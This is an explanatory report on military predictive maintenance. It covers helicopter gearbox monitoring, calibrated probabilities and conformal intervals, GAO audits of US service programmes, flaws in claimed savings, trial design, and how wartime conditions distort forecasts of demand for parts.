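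The helicopter had 25 vibration sensors, eight of them on the main gearbox. Airbus reviewed data covering more than 150 flight hours up to the day of the accident, though data from the final flight was missing. It found no trend or abnormal vibration in any monitored part. The main gearbox had vibrated less than the fleet average.

AIBN gives several reasons why planet-gear bearings are hard to monitor. They produce weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance, so a sensor has to be close. On the H225, a single sensor covered both stages of planet gears. The bearings also move around the gearbox as they turn, and the meshing gears are usually louder than a damaged bearing. Averaging the signal over many turns of a shaft, which removes noise from some measurements, doesn't work for these bearings because their vibration isn't synchronized with the shaft's rotation.

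The main protection against bearing damage was magnetic plugs meant to catch metal flakes in the oil. Engineers had assumed that a damaged bearing would shed enough metal to be noticed well before the gear broke, but the crack grew mostly beneath the surface. The damaged areas shed about 28 square millimetres of metal before the accident, while the limit for removing the gearbox was 50 square millimetres of collected debris or one sufficiently large particle.

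The plugs also missed most of the debris. In tests after a similar accident off Scotland in 2009, the system collected only 12% of it, so a gear would have to shed over 400 square millimetres for the plugs to collect 50. Mechanics inspected the plugs six times in the last 260 flight hours and found nothing. The first warning of metal in the oil came about two seconds after the gearbox began to break up.

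A better algorithm using the same indicators would probably not have helped, because those indicators showed no change. Airbus has since introduced a plug that catches about 50% of debris, but AIBN says the plug could not guarantee a warning if a gear sheds too little metal in time. Because an adequate warning system might not be possible, AIBN recommended that regulators require gearboxes in which no single internal failure can be catastrophic.

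Examining discarded planet gears might have revealed the problem earlier. Few of these gears reached their intended service life before inspectors rejected them. As far as AIBN could establish, Airbus did not cut open any of the rejected gears between the two accidents, so nobody knows whether they had similar cracks.

Sensors inside the gearbox might detect such damage. In laboratory tests described in *Vibration health or alternative monitoring technologies*, close monitoring of a single planet gear revealed damage to the outer ring of its bearing. Acoustic emission, the high-frequency sound given off by cracking metal, worked better than vibration. The sensors needed further development before use in service. *USMC finishes MV-22B program of record* (McDonald, 2026) reports that the US Marine Corps is also working on instruments for the drive system of its Osprey tiltrotor, partly to supply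 data for predictive maintenance.

### Calibrated probabilities

A maintainer who has to weigh a false alarm against a missed failure needs a probability as well as a warning. A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often failures occur. For example, about 10% of the pumps given a 10% chance of failing within 30 days should fail in that time. With the costs used earlier, replacement is worthwhile above a 1% chance. If the model reports 1% when the true chance is 5%, maintainers will leave some pumps in service they should replace.

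Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. In the fleet of 1,000 components, a model that gives every component a 1% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, but it can't identify which ten will fail.

Training methods often distort a model's probabilities. Developers may, as Shamim and colleagues did, add artificial examples of rare cases so that the model doesn't ignore them. Suppose a model learns from equal numbers of failing and healthy pumps and gives one pump a 90% chance of failing, or odds of nine to one. If only one pump in 100 fails in practice, the developer has to multiply those odds by 1/99, which lowers the chance to about 8%.

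Developers can check the model's predictions against records it hasn't seen. They group parts with similar predictions, count the failures in each group and fit a correction. When failures are rare, this takes a lot of data. If 1,000 parts each have a predicted 1% chance of failing and ten fail, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, even though the observed rate matches the prediction. New operating conditions can also make the predicted chances inaccurate.

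### Conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction adds a range to an estimate by using the model's past errors. Suppose a developer has a model of remaining life and sets aside 19 engines that it did not train on, all with known lives. The developer takes one estimate for each engine, at a comparable stage, and sorts the 19 errors by size. For a 90% interval, the rule is to take the error in position:

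(number of engines + 1) × 0.90, rounded up

Here, 20 × 0.90 = 18, so the interval uses the 18th smallest error. If that error is 30 hours and the model estimates that a new engine has 100 hours left, the interval is 70 to 130 hours. A maintainer who mainly wants to avoid replacing engines too late can use only the overestimates to set a lower limit.

The method guarantees that such intervals contain the true life at least 90% of the time on average. It works with any model, but a poor model will have very wide intervals. The guarantee assumes that the new engine and the 19 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. The new engine's error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are sorted, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the smallest 18.

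The number of recorded failures limits what the method can guarantee. A 90% interval needs at least nine engines with known lifetimes, a 95% interval needs 19, and a 99% interval needs 99. With two recorded failures, the method can guarantee at most a 67% interval. Thousands of readings from one engine don't raise this limit, because they all lead up to the same failure.

The 90% is also an average over many possible sets of 19 engines. With about one set in 20, the intervals will be so narrow that they contain the true life of fewer than 77% of future engines. The average also covers engines of every kind, so intervals could be right for nearly all healthy engines and wrong for many that are about to fail.

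Predictive maintenance can break the assumption of exchangeability. If mechanics replace every engine that the model flags, the only engines with known lifespans will be those whose failures the model missed. The model's errors on these engines don't represent its errors across the whole fleet, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

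## What have military programmes shown in the field?

The US services credit predictive maintenance with hundreds of millions of dollars in savings and a few prevented accidents, but the published figures seldom come from a comparison with similar units that did not use it. GAO's 2022 audit of the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force found that the services did not regularly replace parts in response to forecasts and generally lacked metrics. Army aviation officials told GAO that they could give examples of success but lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

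### Progress since the 2022 audit

GAO made the same four recommendations to each service. As of its latest update in January 2026, it had closed nine of the 16.

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one office in charge | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Write an implementation plan | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Set metrics and goals | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
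| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Closed | Open |

GAO had closed its recommendations on metrics and monitoring only for the Navy. The Navy now tracks the hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flight hour and the average time between failures, and its 2025 guidance calls for annual reports. The Army expected to work out its metrics in about 2027. The Air Force had planned to finish its own by December 2025 but had sent GAO no update. GAO closes a recommendation once a service has the plan or procedure in place, so closure doesn't show that fewer machines are breaking down.

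A poor metric can also make a useless programme look good. In its early pilots, the Navy aimed to cut reactive maintenance to 20% of all maintenance on the F/A-18 and 38% on its destroyers. Suppose a squadron does 100 jobs a month, 40 of them after a breakdown. If false warnings lead it to do 60 needless replacements as well, the total rises to 160 jobs and the reactive share falls from 40% to 25%, even though the number of breakdowns hasn't changed. Counting maintenance hours per flight hour, as the Navy now does, would reveal the extra work.

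### The savings the services claim

GAO collected these figures from the services in 2022. They are the services' own estimates, mostly based on existing maintenance statistics and professional judgement.

| Equipment | Number or period | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Army UH-60 helicopters | Six years | $215 million and 5,324 maintenance hours |
| Army CH-47 helicopters | Aviation battalions | $24 million and 6,237 maintenance hours |
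| Army tactical trucks and other wheeled vehicles | About 2,500 over six years | $24 million |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | Five fiscal years | $100 million from changed maintenance intervals |
| Navy F/A-18s and related jets | About 400 since 2019 | $110 million |
| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | 18 months | 32% less downtime and 69% fewer maintenance hours |
| Air Force C-5 transports | Eight in under two years | $1.2 million and 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance |
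| Air Force B-1 bombers | Ten in two years | $5 million |

For each maintenance hour saved, the Army claimed savings of about $40,000 on the UH-60 and $3,800 on the CH-47. These amounts far exceed the cost of an hour's labour, so most of the savings must come from parts, or from damage that the Army believes would otherwise have happened. An estimate of avoided damage depends heavily on how many of the removed parts would have failed, and how badly.

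Some of the gains did not depend on predicting failures. An Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in 2018 by adjusting the intervals for routine tasks such as oil changes, more than the Army reported saving on the UH-60 over six years. A contractor's analysis also located a shorted wire that B-1 mechanics could not find, which may have saved hundreds of hours of searching. These benefits came from keeping and studying good data, and they provide little evidence of how well a model can forecast breakdowns.

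Results were more limited for ground vehicles. The Army began pilots on wheeled vehicles in 2012 and tried commercial prediction software on its Stryker and Bradley armoured vehicles in the late 2010s. GAO found that predictive maintenance for the Army's ground combat vehicles was still at the pilot stage in June 2022, and that officials did not have enough past data to tell whether any change was due to predictive maintenance alone.

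Aviation had the same difficulty much earlier. *Effectiveness of Condition Based Maintenance in Army Aviation*, a 2009 thesis by Army major Gaguzis, found that units got more flying for each dollar spent, but it had too little data to support major conclusions.

### Air Force replacement by age

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which manages the service's aircraft from purchase to retirement, uses two methods of predictive maintenance. Sensor-based algorithms search an aircraft's data for signs of damage. Enhanced reliability-centred maintenance uses the fleet's maintenance records to estimate how long a part lasts, and mechanics replace it at about that age. Many older aircraft have few sensors, so Air Mobility Command, which flies the tankers and transports, planned to use maintenance records for about 80% of its programme, according to Federal News Network's *Air Force has high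 hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness*.

Under Air Mobility Command's plan for the KC-135 tankers at Fairchild Air Force Base, mechanics were to replace parts at their estimated life expectancy instead of waiting for them to break. The command expected the project to save millions of dollars. Replacing parts by age is close to ordinary preventive maintenance, except that the interval comes from the fleet's records.

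Replacing parts early can prevent failures only if the parts wear out, and it uses more parts. If a pump fails at a constant rate, a new one is as likely to fail in the next hour as an old one, so replacing it early does not reduce the risk of failure. Suppose instead that pumps wear out, lasting 893 hours on average, with 80% failing between about 470 and 1,320 hours (a Weibull distribution, the usual formula for wear, with a shape of 3 and a scale of 1,000 hours).

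| Policy | Failures per 10,000 flight hours | Pumps used per 10,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the pump to fail | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Replace it at 500 hours | 2.4 | 20.6 |

Replacing pumps at 500 hours prevents 78% of failures but uses 84% more pumps. AviationPros' *How the United States Air Force is Integrating RFID and CBM+* reports that unscheduled removals could fall by up to 80%, depending on the part. To judge whether such a reduction is worthwhile, a planner also needs to know how many extra parts it would require. The Air Force's KC-135 programme ran out of replacements within three years, and officials told GAO that a lack of parts had also limited predictive maintenance on the B-1.

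The Air Force uses software called PANDA to manage both methods. When the service made it the official system for predictive maintenance in 2023, PANDA covered 16 groups of aircraft and routinely produced over 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. That number shows wide deployment but doesn't measure accuracy, because false alarms would also add to it. An evaluator would want to know how many of the alerts maintainers acted on and how many of the removed parts were damaged.

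C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2023), a case study by the company whose platform runs PANDA, describes sensor algorithms deployed across the B-1B and then extended to the C-5 in January 2023. One of its main results is a shorter time between extracting an aircraft's data and producing an alert. Speed can matter a great deal, as it did for the S-92 bearing that failed four flight hours after the damage became detectable, but this result does not measure whether the alerts were correct.

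The Air Force has kept extending these methods to more equipment. Early tests covered C-5M transports and KC-135R tankers at ten bases, according to Air Force Times' *It ain't broke, but still fix it*. In 2026 officials told DefenseScoop that the reliability software already used for T-38 and C-130 engines would soon cover the F100 fighter engine. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees bomber programmes, said getting reliable insights from old aircraft data was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice".

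### The C-130J troubleshooting tool

AMATS, the tool that airmen built for the C-130J, seems to produce its savings mainly through diagnosis. Roza reports that it uses the aircraft's fault data to identify which part broke and why, then forecasts when the fault might recur. Before AMATS, maintainers could spend 12 hours on a fault without finding the cause, and the parts they swapped on a guess often cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

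The claimed saving of $180 million is plausible if the tool has stopped a lot of this guesswork. At $50,000 a part, it would mean about 3,600 fewer replacements. An evaluator could check this fairly easily by using supply records to count the parts squadrons replaced per fault before and after they got AMATS, and comparing the change with that in squadrons still without it. It is also easier to verify that a needless replacement was avoided than that a future failure was, because if the aircraft keeps flying without the fault and with its original parts, those parts were good.

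Lockheed Martin says one operator, which it doesn't name, reported using about 15% less fuel with HercFusion, the company's tool for the C-130. Fuel use also depends on routes, loads and the weather, so checking whether the tool made the difference would require a comparison with similar flights by aircraft without it.

### Marine Corps tools in 2026

The U.S. Marine Corps' *2026 Marine Corps Aviation Plan* (2026) makes AI one of the main parts of the service's modernisation, including in predictive maintenance and aviation supply. Officials told DefenseScoop that the Marine Corps had catalogued every consumable item for the F-35 and used its prototype tools to draw up two "notional" packages of parts. An evaluator could test such packages without sending them anywhere by comparing them with the parts squadrons used on past deployments.

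The service also planned to give a forecasting tool, the Maintenance Assessment Tool, to a unit at Yuma, Arizona, in the summer of 2026. Lieutenant General Swan said it would be good enough if the tool could predict when parts would break with a probability of "90% or so". If this means that 90% of warnings should be correct, the tool could meet the standard and still miss most failures. In the Army's Apache trial, 90% of the warnings from fixed thresholds were correct, but the thresholds detected only a quarter of the faults.

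Seck (2026) reported that in October Marine Corps Osprey squadrons were getting an AI tool to raise their readiness, after lawmakers had questioned the service about its sharp decline. A year earlier, the software company Virtualitics (2025) had announced a contract to forecast demand and help allocate resources for the Ospreys of the 2nd Marine Aircraft Wing. The company promised less downtime but gave no results. Any later rise in the Osprey's readiness will be hard to interpret.

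### Why before-and-after savings mislead

Services tend to introduce a new tool where things are going badly, and very bad results usually improve by themselves. Suppose 100 aircraft are equally reliable and each breaks down four times a year on average. By chance alone, the worst ten will average about eight breakdowns in a year. If a service then tries a useless tool on those ten, they will average four the next year, and the tool will seem to have halved the number of breakdowns. In a real fleet some aircraft are less reliable than others, so the fall would be smaller, but part of it would still be due to chance.

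The Air Force told GAO that it chose components for predictive maintenance partly because they were among those that most reduced readiness. The Navy rushed its F/A-18 tool into service because physiological episodes, such as oxygen deprivation among crews, were increasing. Across several types of aircraft, they had risen from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017. Episodes later fell by about 80%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance, and a fault may well have caused the earlier rise. But the Navy was probably looking for other remedies at the same time, so the tool may explain only part of the fall.

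Selection can also favour units that are likely to do well. According to Air Force officials, the service chose the B-1 and KC-135 for more intensive work partly because the people responsible for their maintenance were keen on it. It also looked for components with enough spares in stock. These results are therefore a poor guide to what a less enthusiastic unit that is short of spares would achieve.

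Predictive maintenance is often introduced alongside other repairs and upgrades, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The Navy put its first shipboard pilot on the destroyer USS Mason because the ship was due for an overhaul, which made it easier to install sensors. A newly overhauled ship should break down less even without sensors. The Marine Corps is improving the Osprey's wiring and seeking stronger gearboxes while it introduces AI, according to the defence publication Janes. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force's New Sustainment Plan* reports that the Air Force has begun copying the Navy's approach to sustainment in the hope of raising readiness.

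In a pilot aboard the USS Mason, the crew at first ignored the tool's prompts, and some of the algorithms did turn out to be wrong. For a second demonstration, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Because the Navy made both changes together, the results don't show how much of the increase was due to better predictions and how much to coaching.

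Simple comparisons can also hide a benefit. Aircraft tend to become less available as they age, so a programme that keeps availability level may be working well. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Effects of Large-Scale Maintenance Actions* addresses this problem for a different kind of work, major modifications, by comparing the availability of six Air Force fleets afterwards with what could be expected without the modifications.

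Finally, nobody observes an avoided failure. In the earlier example, eight of a model's 58 warnings were correct, and each real failure would have cost $2 million. An official who counted all 58 replacements as avoided failures would claim $116 million, about eight times the true saving. The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that predictive maintenance on the H-1 avoided 29 emergency landings. To check that estimate, an evaluator would need to know how damaged the removed parts were and how often parts in that condition force a landing.

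### How to run a fair comparison

A service rarely has enough software, sensors and trainers to equip every unit at once, so some units receive a tool later than others. The service can use this delay to measure the tool's effect. Suppose 12 similar squadrons are due to receive a tool. The service records their results for three months, then gives the tool to three squadrons each quarter, in random order. The squadrons still waiting show what would have happened without it. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial.

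The basic calculation subtracts the change in the waiting squadrons from the change in the equipped ones:

effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

If the mission capable rate rises from 60% to 66% in squadrons with the tool and from 60% to 64% in those without it, the estimated effect is two percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of only the squadrons with the tool would have put the effect at six. Drawing lots to decide which squadrons get the tool first prevents commanders from choosing the worst or the most enthusiastic. The analysis should also count every squadron that received the tool, even if its mechanics ignored the warnings, so that the estimate reflects how the tool will perform in practice.

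Shared stocks can bias a comparison between squadrons that have the tool and squadrons still waiting for it. If squadrons with the tool order pumps early, they may use up the stock and leave the others with grounded aircraft. The tool would then seem to work even if it had only moved the shortage from one squadron to another. The service should therefore track availability and total parts use across the whole fleet, or compare groups that draw on separate stocks.

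Evaluators can measure the model's precision directly by running it in the waiting squadrons and hiding its warnings from mechanics. If the model flags 100 parts and 15 fail within the stated period, its precision is 15%. For any part whose failure could endanger a crew, the evaluators would have to give mechanics the warning and rely on examining the removed part instead.

The trial must also record enough failures for its result to be clear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in failures, at the usual 95% confidence, evaluators need about 350 failures without the tool and 280 in the same number of flight hours with it. If the tool halves failures, about 50 and 25 are enough. Evaluators will need more if some squadrons are much less reliable than others. A common fault such as a leaking seal may occur often enough within months, but a rare gearbox failure never will.

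### Should adoption wait for a trial?

Supporters of faster adoption can argue that it would save lives. The Army told GAO that predictive maintenance had helped it avoid four serious aircraft accidents, and the commander of its aviation and missile command said that the Apache gearbox warning may have saved two people.

An ordinary trial could not settle whether predictive-maintenance warnings prevent accidents, even if commanders were willing to withhold some of the warnings. If the warnings had no effect, twelve accidents would still split eight to four, or more unevenly, between two halves of a fleet about 39% of the time. For critical parts, an engineer's examination of a damaged bearing is better evidence than any accident count. Such evidence justifies acting on a warning that a specialist can confirm, but not replacing thousands of less critical parts based on maintenance records,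 which is how the Air Force planned to do most of the predictive maintenance on its tankers and transports.

The other argument is that the military has too few maintainers to keep working inefficiently. According to GAO, the four services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintainers in 2021 than in 2007. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reported that Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for materiel readiness, said in May 2026 that the department's repair depots did not have enough workers for the work already planned and that there was no short-term fix.

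Mechanics are in short supply, but there is little evidence that forecasting relieves the shortage. The Army's reported savings on the UH-60 come to about 890 hours a year, roughly half of one full-time mechanic's work. Maintainers at one site told GAO that recording predictive work separately took time away from more urgent jobs, and officials expected training to add to the burden at first. False warnings also do more harm when mechanics are scarce, because removing a part needlessly takes a mechanic away from a broken aircraft.

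The services could also test these tools while adopting them, because they introduce them in stages. The Marine Corps was starting with one unit at Yuma, and the Air Force has been adding aircraft to its programme since 2016. Choosing the order of units and aircraft by lot would have delayed neither programme, although some units in urgent need might have had to wait longer. Supporters would gain from the results too. Kelleher said that the Pentagon had struggled to show "how much readiness your next marginal dollar will buy", and that maintenance had lost out in the budget as a result.

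## What happens to forecasts when conditions change?

Even a fair trial at a peacetime base would not show how well a model forecasts in war. The problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. In wartime, crews fly more, often from hotter or dustier places, and the enemy damages equipment and supply lines. During the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, requests for some Army parts ran at two to three times the forecast. The Army made those forecasts with older methods, but a model trained on the same peacetime records would have lacked the same information.

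### Changes in inputs, failure rates and links

A model's inputs can move outside the range it was trained on. In Iraq, troops drove Humvees six to eight times as much as in training and flew helicopters two to three times as much as usual, officials told the Los Angeles Times (2004). A simple formula can allow for this if someone knows the planned hours. For a pump that fails once every 250 flight hours, the formula forecasts two failures in 500 hours and 4.8 in 1,200. Gradient-boosted trees trained only on data up to 500 hours will group 1,200 hours with 500, so their forecast stays at two.

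Heat and dust can also change sensor readings. *A Multi-head Attention Fusion Network for Industrial Prognostics under Discrete Operational Conditions* (2026) treats a sensor signal as the sum of a steady wear trend, jumps caused by changes in operating conditions, and noise. Suppose healthy pumps run at 60°C at a temperate base and failing ones at 80°C. At a desert base that is 20 degrees hotter, healthy pumps may also reach 80°C, and a model trained at the temperate base would flag them all as failing. Subtracting the air temperature from each reading would fix this, unless the heat also makes the pumps wear out faster.

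Failures can also become more common but look the same. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Army was replacing the tracks on its tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles at four times the normal rate. A worn track presumably looked much the same in Iraq as in training, so the signs of wear would still have been useful. But a stock target based on the peacetime rate would have been far too low.

The number of warnings can hide such a change. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 parts, the model detects 80% of failures and flags 5% of healthy parts. If the number of failing parts rises from 10 to 40, warnings rise only from about 58 to 80. Precision improves from 14% to 40%, so maintainers may think the model is getting better, but it now misses eight failures instead of two.

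Finally, the link between inputs and failures can change. In 2022, the US Army sent Ukraine's forces some of the Humvees it kept in Kuwait. When they reached Poland, a tyre on one had shredded because of dry rot, and the spare that replaced it then shredded too, according to Defense News' *Equipment for Ukraine drawn from Kuwait wasn't combat ready, IG says* (2023). A model trained on vehicles in regular use would link tyre failures to mileage and forecast almost none for a parked Humvee. This kind of change is the hardest to notice because low mileage is an ordinary input.

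These changes often happen together. Much of the extra track wear in Iraq must have come from extra driving, so a forecast based on miles driven might have predicted part of the increase.

### Effects on a spares kit

In the earlier kit example, doubling the average number of pump failures from two to four cut the chance that five spares are enough from about 98% to 79%, and the squadron needed eight spares to bring it back to about 98%. The effect on the aircraft depends heavily on cannibalisation. Suppose again that 20 aircraft each have 100 different parts that behave like the pump, and that the failure rate of every part doubles.

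| Average failures of each part in 30 days | Chance that five spares cover one part | Aircraft with no missing parts, if shortages fall at random | Aircraft with no missing parts, with full cannibalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| 4 | 79% | 13% | 76% |

Mechanics who can freely move parts between aircraft would keep most of the squadron flying despite the bad forecast, but moving the parts would take time, and they would have twice as many failures to handle.

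### Shortages in Iraq

GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2005) examined nine items that military reports and other accounts had described as scarce in Iraq, and found shortages of seven. GAO chose items that were likely to have run short, so this is not an estimate of how often the supply system failed. The report attributed the shortages to outdated and underfunded war reserves, inaccurate forecasts, late funding, slow purchasing and poor distribution. Inaccurate forecasts contributed to the shortages of track shoes (the segments of a tank's track), lithium batteries, tyres and ration packs.

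The Army's software normally forecast demand from the average of the previous 24 months. Army regulations called for a wartime setting, but the software didn't have one. Managers therefore made their own estimates, often without knowing how many troops would deploy or how long they would fight. They forecast monthly demand of 11,125 track shoes for Abrams tanks, but units requested 23,462 in April 2003. For five-ton truck tyres, they forecast 1,497 and units requested 4,800.

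The Army also had reserves for war, but had not updated its calculation of how much it needed since 1999.

| Item | War reserve in stock, March 2003 | Requests worldwide, April 2003 | Days of April's demand in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrams track shoes | 5,623 | 23,462 | 7 |
| Bradley track shoes | 5,695 | 20,678 | 8 |
| Five-ton truck tyres | 16 | 4,800 | 0.1 |

The target of 5,626 Bradley track shoes was wrong, and the reserve was already slightly above it, so more money to meet the target would not have helped. The Army had only 16 of the 259 tyres it was supposed to hold, but even 259 would have lasted less than two days.

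Other shortages had less to do with forecasting. In the summer of 2002, planners consulted the command responsible for batteries, which received $38.2 million to expand production. Manufacturers still made only about 115,000 batteries in April 2003, when units requested about 331,000, and new orders took six months. Monthly demand for body armour plates rose from about 9,600 in December 2002 to 479,000 a year later, partly because commanders decided in October 2003 that all US personnel in the region should have them, which a model of wear and breakage could not have predicted.

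The Marine Corps based its forecasts on operational plans, including the number of troops, the distance and the expected number of days. In the first 90 days, units needed 88% of the repairable item types and 62% of the consumable item types on its list. Like precision, these figures show how much of the list was useful but not which needed items were missing. GAO noted that the Marine Corps had not checked whether the quantities were right. The results suggest that operational plans are useful inputs, but they don't prove that the Marine Corps forecast better than the Army.

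The shortages affected units differently. Some in the 3rd Infantry Division said they had abandoned equipment for lack of tyres, while the 4th Infantry Division reported no such effect. Supply could also recover. According to the Los Angeles Times, the readiness of the Army's Black Hawk helicopters in Iraq rose from 66% to 80% between December 2003 and October 2004, despite heavy use. The head of the Defense Logistics Agency attributed the agency's successes in Iraq to early planning, lessons from earlier conflicts and stockpiles of high-demand items, but admitted that some demand had exceeded projections (Route Fifty, *Architectures guide logistics overhaul*, 2004).

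A machine-learning model might have reduced some of these errors if planners had given it the expected mileage and number of vehicles. Without those inputs, it would have had little information beyond the 24-month average.

### The pandemic, Ukraine and the war on Iran

The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted forecasts in the opposite direction. Airlines grounded much of their fleets in 2020, which reduced demand for parts, while factory closures delayed some parts. Records from such a period can distort later forecasts. Suppose a base flies 500 hours a month for a year, then 100 hours a month for a year, and needs one pump per 250 hours. A forecast based on the 24-month average would be 1.2 pumps a month, but the base will need two when flying returns to normal. Forecasting demand per flight hour avoids this error, provided that aircraft don't develop new faults while parked.

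When the order for 29 Humvees for Ukraine came in August 2022, Army records listed 28 as fully mission capable, but only three were ready. Faults included dead batteries, fluid leaks and broken door latches. To meet the deadline, a contractor took parts from other Humvees, including a transmission. A forecast based on those records would have predicted that one vehicle needed work, when 26 did. Such an error comes from inspection and record-keeping, so a better algorithm using the same records would have repeated it.

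The US and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. In April, the Air Force's chief of staff said the operation had increased flying hours (Military Times' *Air, Space Forces request over $24 billion* (2026)). GAO noted that cost projections for the F-35 in fiscal 2027 predated the war and might not cover the extra hours, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes how US forces also dispersed, often to bases they had not used before. A forecasting model has no local data to learn from at a base with no history.

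The Washington Examiner's *Air Force's 'NASCAR pit crews' forced into overdrive by Iran war* (2026) reports a congressional count of at least 42 US aircraft lost or damaged. Some of the damaged KC-135 tankers will take a year or two to repair. Battle damage can create demand for wing panels or structural parts that rarely wear out in peacetime, and a model trained on ordinary failures would forecast almost none of that demand.

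These reports show that conditions changed, but they don't compare forecast and actual demand for parts. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the Defense Department put the war's cost at $33.4 billion by late June. Munitions made up $22.3 billion of that estimate, and the rest was equipment losses and additional operating costs. The $14 billion gap in Air Force parts that Stassis reported in September doesn't measure wartime forecasting error either, because the service had underfunded parts for years. Depot delays had also grown before the war. The share of Air Force aircraft maintenance finished late rose from 31% in fiscal 2019 to 73% in fiscal 2024, and unplanned work was a major factor.

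### How long a change takes to show

If a base requests a pump 0.5 times a month on average, a planner expects nine requests in 18 months. Suppose the planner investigates if there are 15 or more. If the rate hasn't changed, there is about a 4% chance of a false alarm. If the rate doubled at the start of the 18 months, there is a 79% chance of reaching 15. Detecting a doubling therefore takes about a year and a half by the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real change.

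| Requests a month before the change | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 4.5 months |
| 10 | 4 weeks |

Larger changes in demand can be detected sooner. For a part with 0.5 requests a month, a fourfold rise takes about three and a half months to detect, while a 50% rise takes five years. These figures assume that requests arrive independently and that the planner tests once, at the end. Detection takes longer when requests are clustered, and testing every month makes a false alarm more likely. If a service applied the 18-month test to 10,000 parts whose demand had not changed, it would flag about 400 of them.

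Pooling requests across parts makes a change easier to detect if many of the parts change together. Twenty parts that each average 0.5 requests a month average ten a month in total. If all their rates double, a planner who investigates at 16 or more requests has an 84% chance of noticing within one month, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If only five of the parts change, the total rises by a quarter, and detecting the change takes about 11 months. If only one changes, detection takes about 21 years, much longer than if the planner watched that part alone. It therefore makes sense to pool parts that share a cause of failure, such as exposure to dust.

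Changes in inputs can show up within days, because sensors take readings on every flight. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of readings by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With 100 independent readings in each set, a gap above about 19 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If 30% of flights in the training data took place above 35°C and 60% of current flights do, the gap is at least 30 points. The test can detect a change in conditions, but it does not measure whether the forecasts are still accurate, and it can miss a change in how the inputs relate to failures.

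### Retraining

Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI cannot make up for the lack of wartime data, and that kits based on peacetime data may be inadequate in war. But they noted that regular retraining can help a model adapt once a war begins. Both points are reasonable, but retraining will help mainly with heavily used parts, because rarely requested ones don't produce enough new data in time.

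Planners can make a forecast respond faster by giving recent data more weight, but this also increases its random variation. If demand doubles, exponential smoothing with α = 0.1 takes about six and a half months to reflect half of the increase. With α = 0.3 it takes about two months, but the forecast's random swings are 83% larger. The Army's 24-month average would reflect only an eighth of the increase after three months.

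After a model is retrained, parts ordered using the new forecast still take time to arrive. If a battery takes six months to arrive, retraining in the first week of a war cannot increase the stock of batteries for the first half-year. The new forecast can still help planners move existing stock to the units that need it most.

In another volume of the same RAND series, *Distributional Shift in Cybersecurity Datasets*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) recommend dividing a dataset into segments to see how quickly old data lose their value. A logistics analyst could train a model on records from 2020, test it on each later year and plot the growth in its errors. This would give a rough estimate of how long the model can go without complete retraining. The study's evidence comes from detecting malware and network intrusions, and data on parts may become outdated more slowly. A test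 on peacetime years also can't show how the model would perform if a war started suddenly. Steier and colleagues add that if only recent data are useful, there are fewer data to train on.

Forecasts based on wartime records can also be wrong. After the main fighting in Iraq, managers raised the reserve target for lithium batteries to more than 1.5 million, or six months' supply at the average wartime demand of 250,000 a month. That reserve would have suited another war like Iraq, fought with the same radios, but these batteries might be the wrong item to stockpile for a different war.

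### Physical models and expert estimates

Engineering formulas can extend a forecast to conditions that nobody has recorded. In the standard formula for ball bearings, for instance, a bearing's life is inversely proportional to the cube of its load. If aircraft fly with 20% more load on a bearing, its expected life falls by 42%, because 1/1.2³ is about 0.58. An engineer can calculate this before the first combat flight. The formula does not account for sand in the bearing or bullet damage to its housing.

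*Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026), a theoretical study, identifies the difference between training and field conditions as the most serious limitation on applying its results. The upper limit on a model's error rises as that difference grows. Building the physics into the model may keep the increase smaller. For example, if a crack grows by the same law in both conditions, only the numbers in the law have to change. The study assumes a single kind of gradual wear, so it does not cover a part that suddenly begins to fail in a new way.

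Another method, domain adaptation, adjusts a model so that it represents readings from old and new conditions similarly. It can often use new readings from machines that have not failed yet, which is very useful early in a deployment. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) surveys such methods for jet engines. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) combines domain adaptation with physics. However, if engines in the desert give different readings because they are wearing out faster, making the readings look alike may remove the evidence of that wear.

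Experts can supply estimates where there are no records. In the earlier example of a new desert site, other bases averaged one pump failure per 1,000 hours, and the true rate at the site was one per 100 hours. Suppose an engineer who knows about the dust guesses one per 500 hours, and the planner counts this guess as two failures in 1,000 hours. After three failures in the first 300 hours, the estimate is (2 + 3) / (1,000 + 300), or one failure per 260 hours. Although the engineer's guess was far too optimistic, it raises the share of actual failures that the forecast covers from 22% to 38%.

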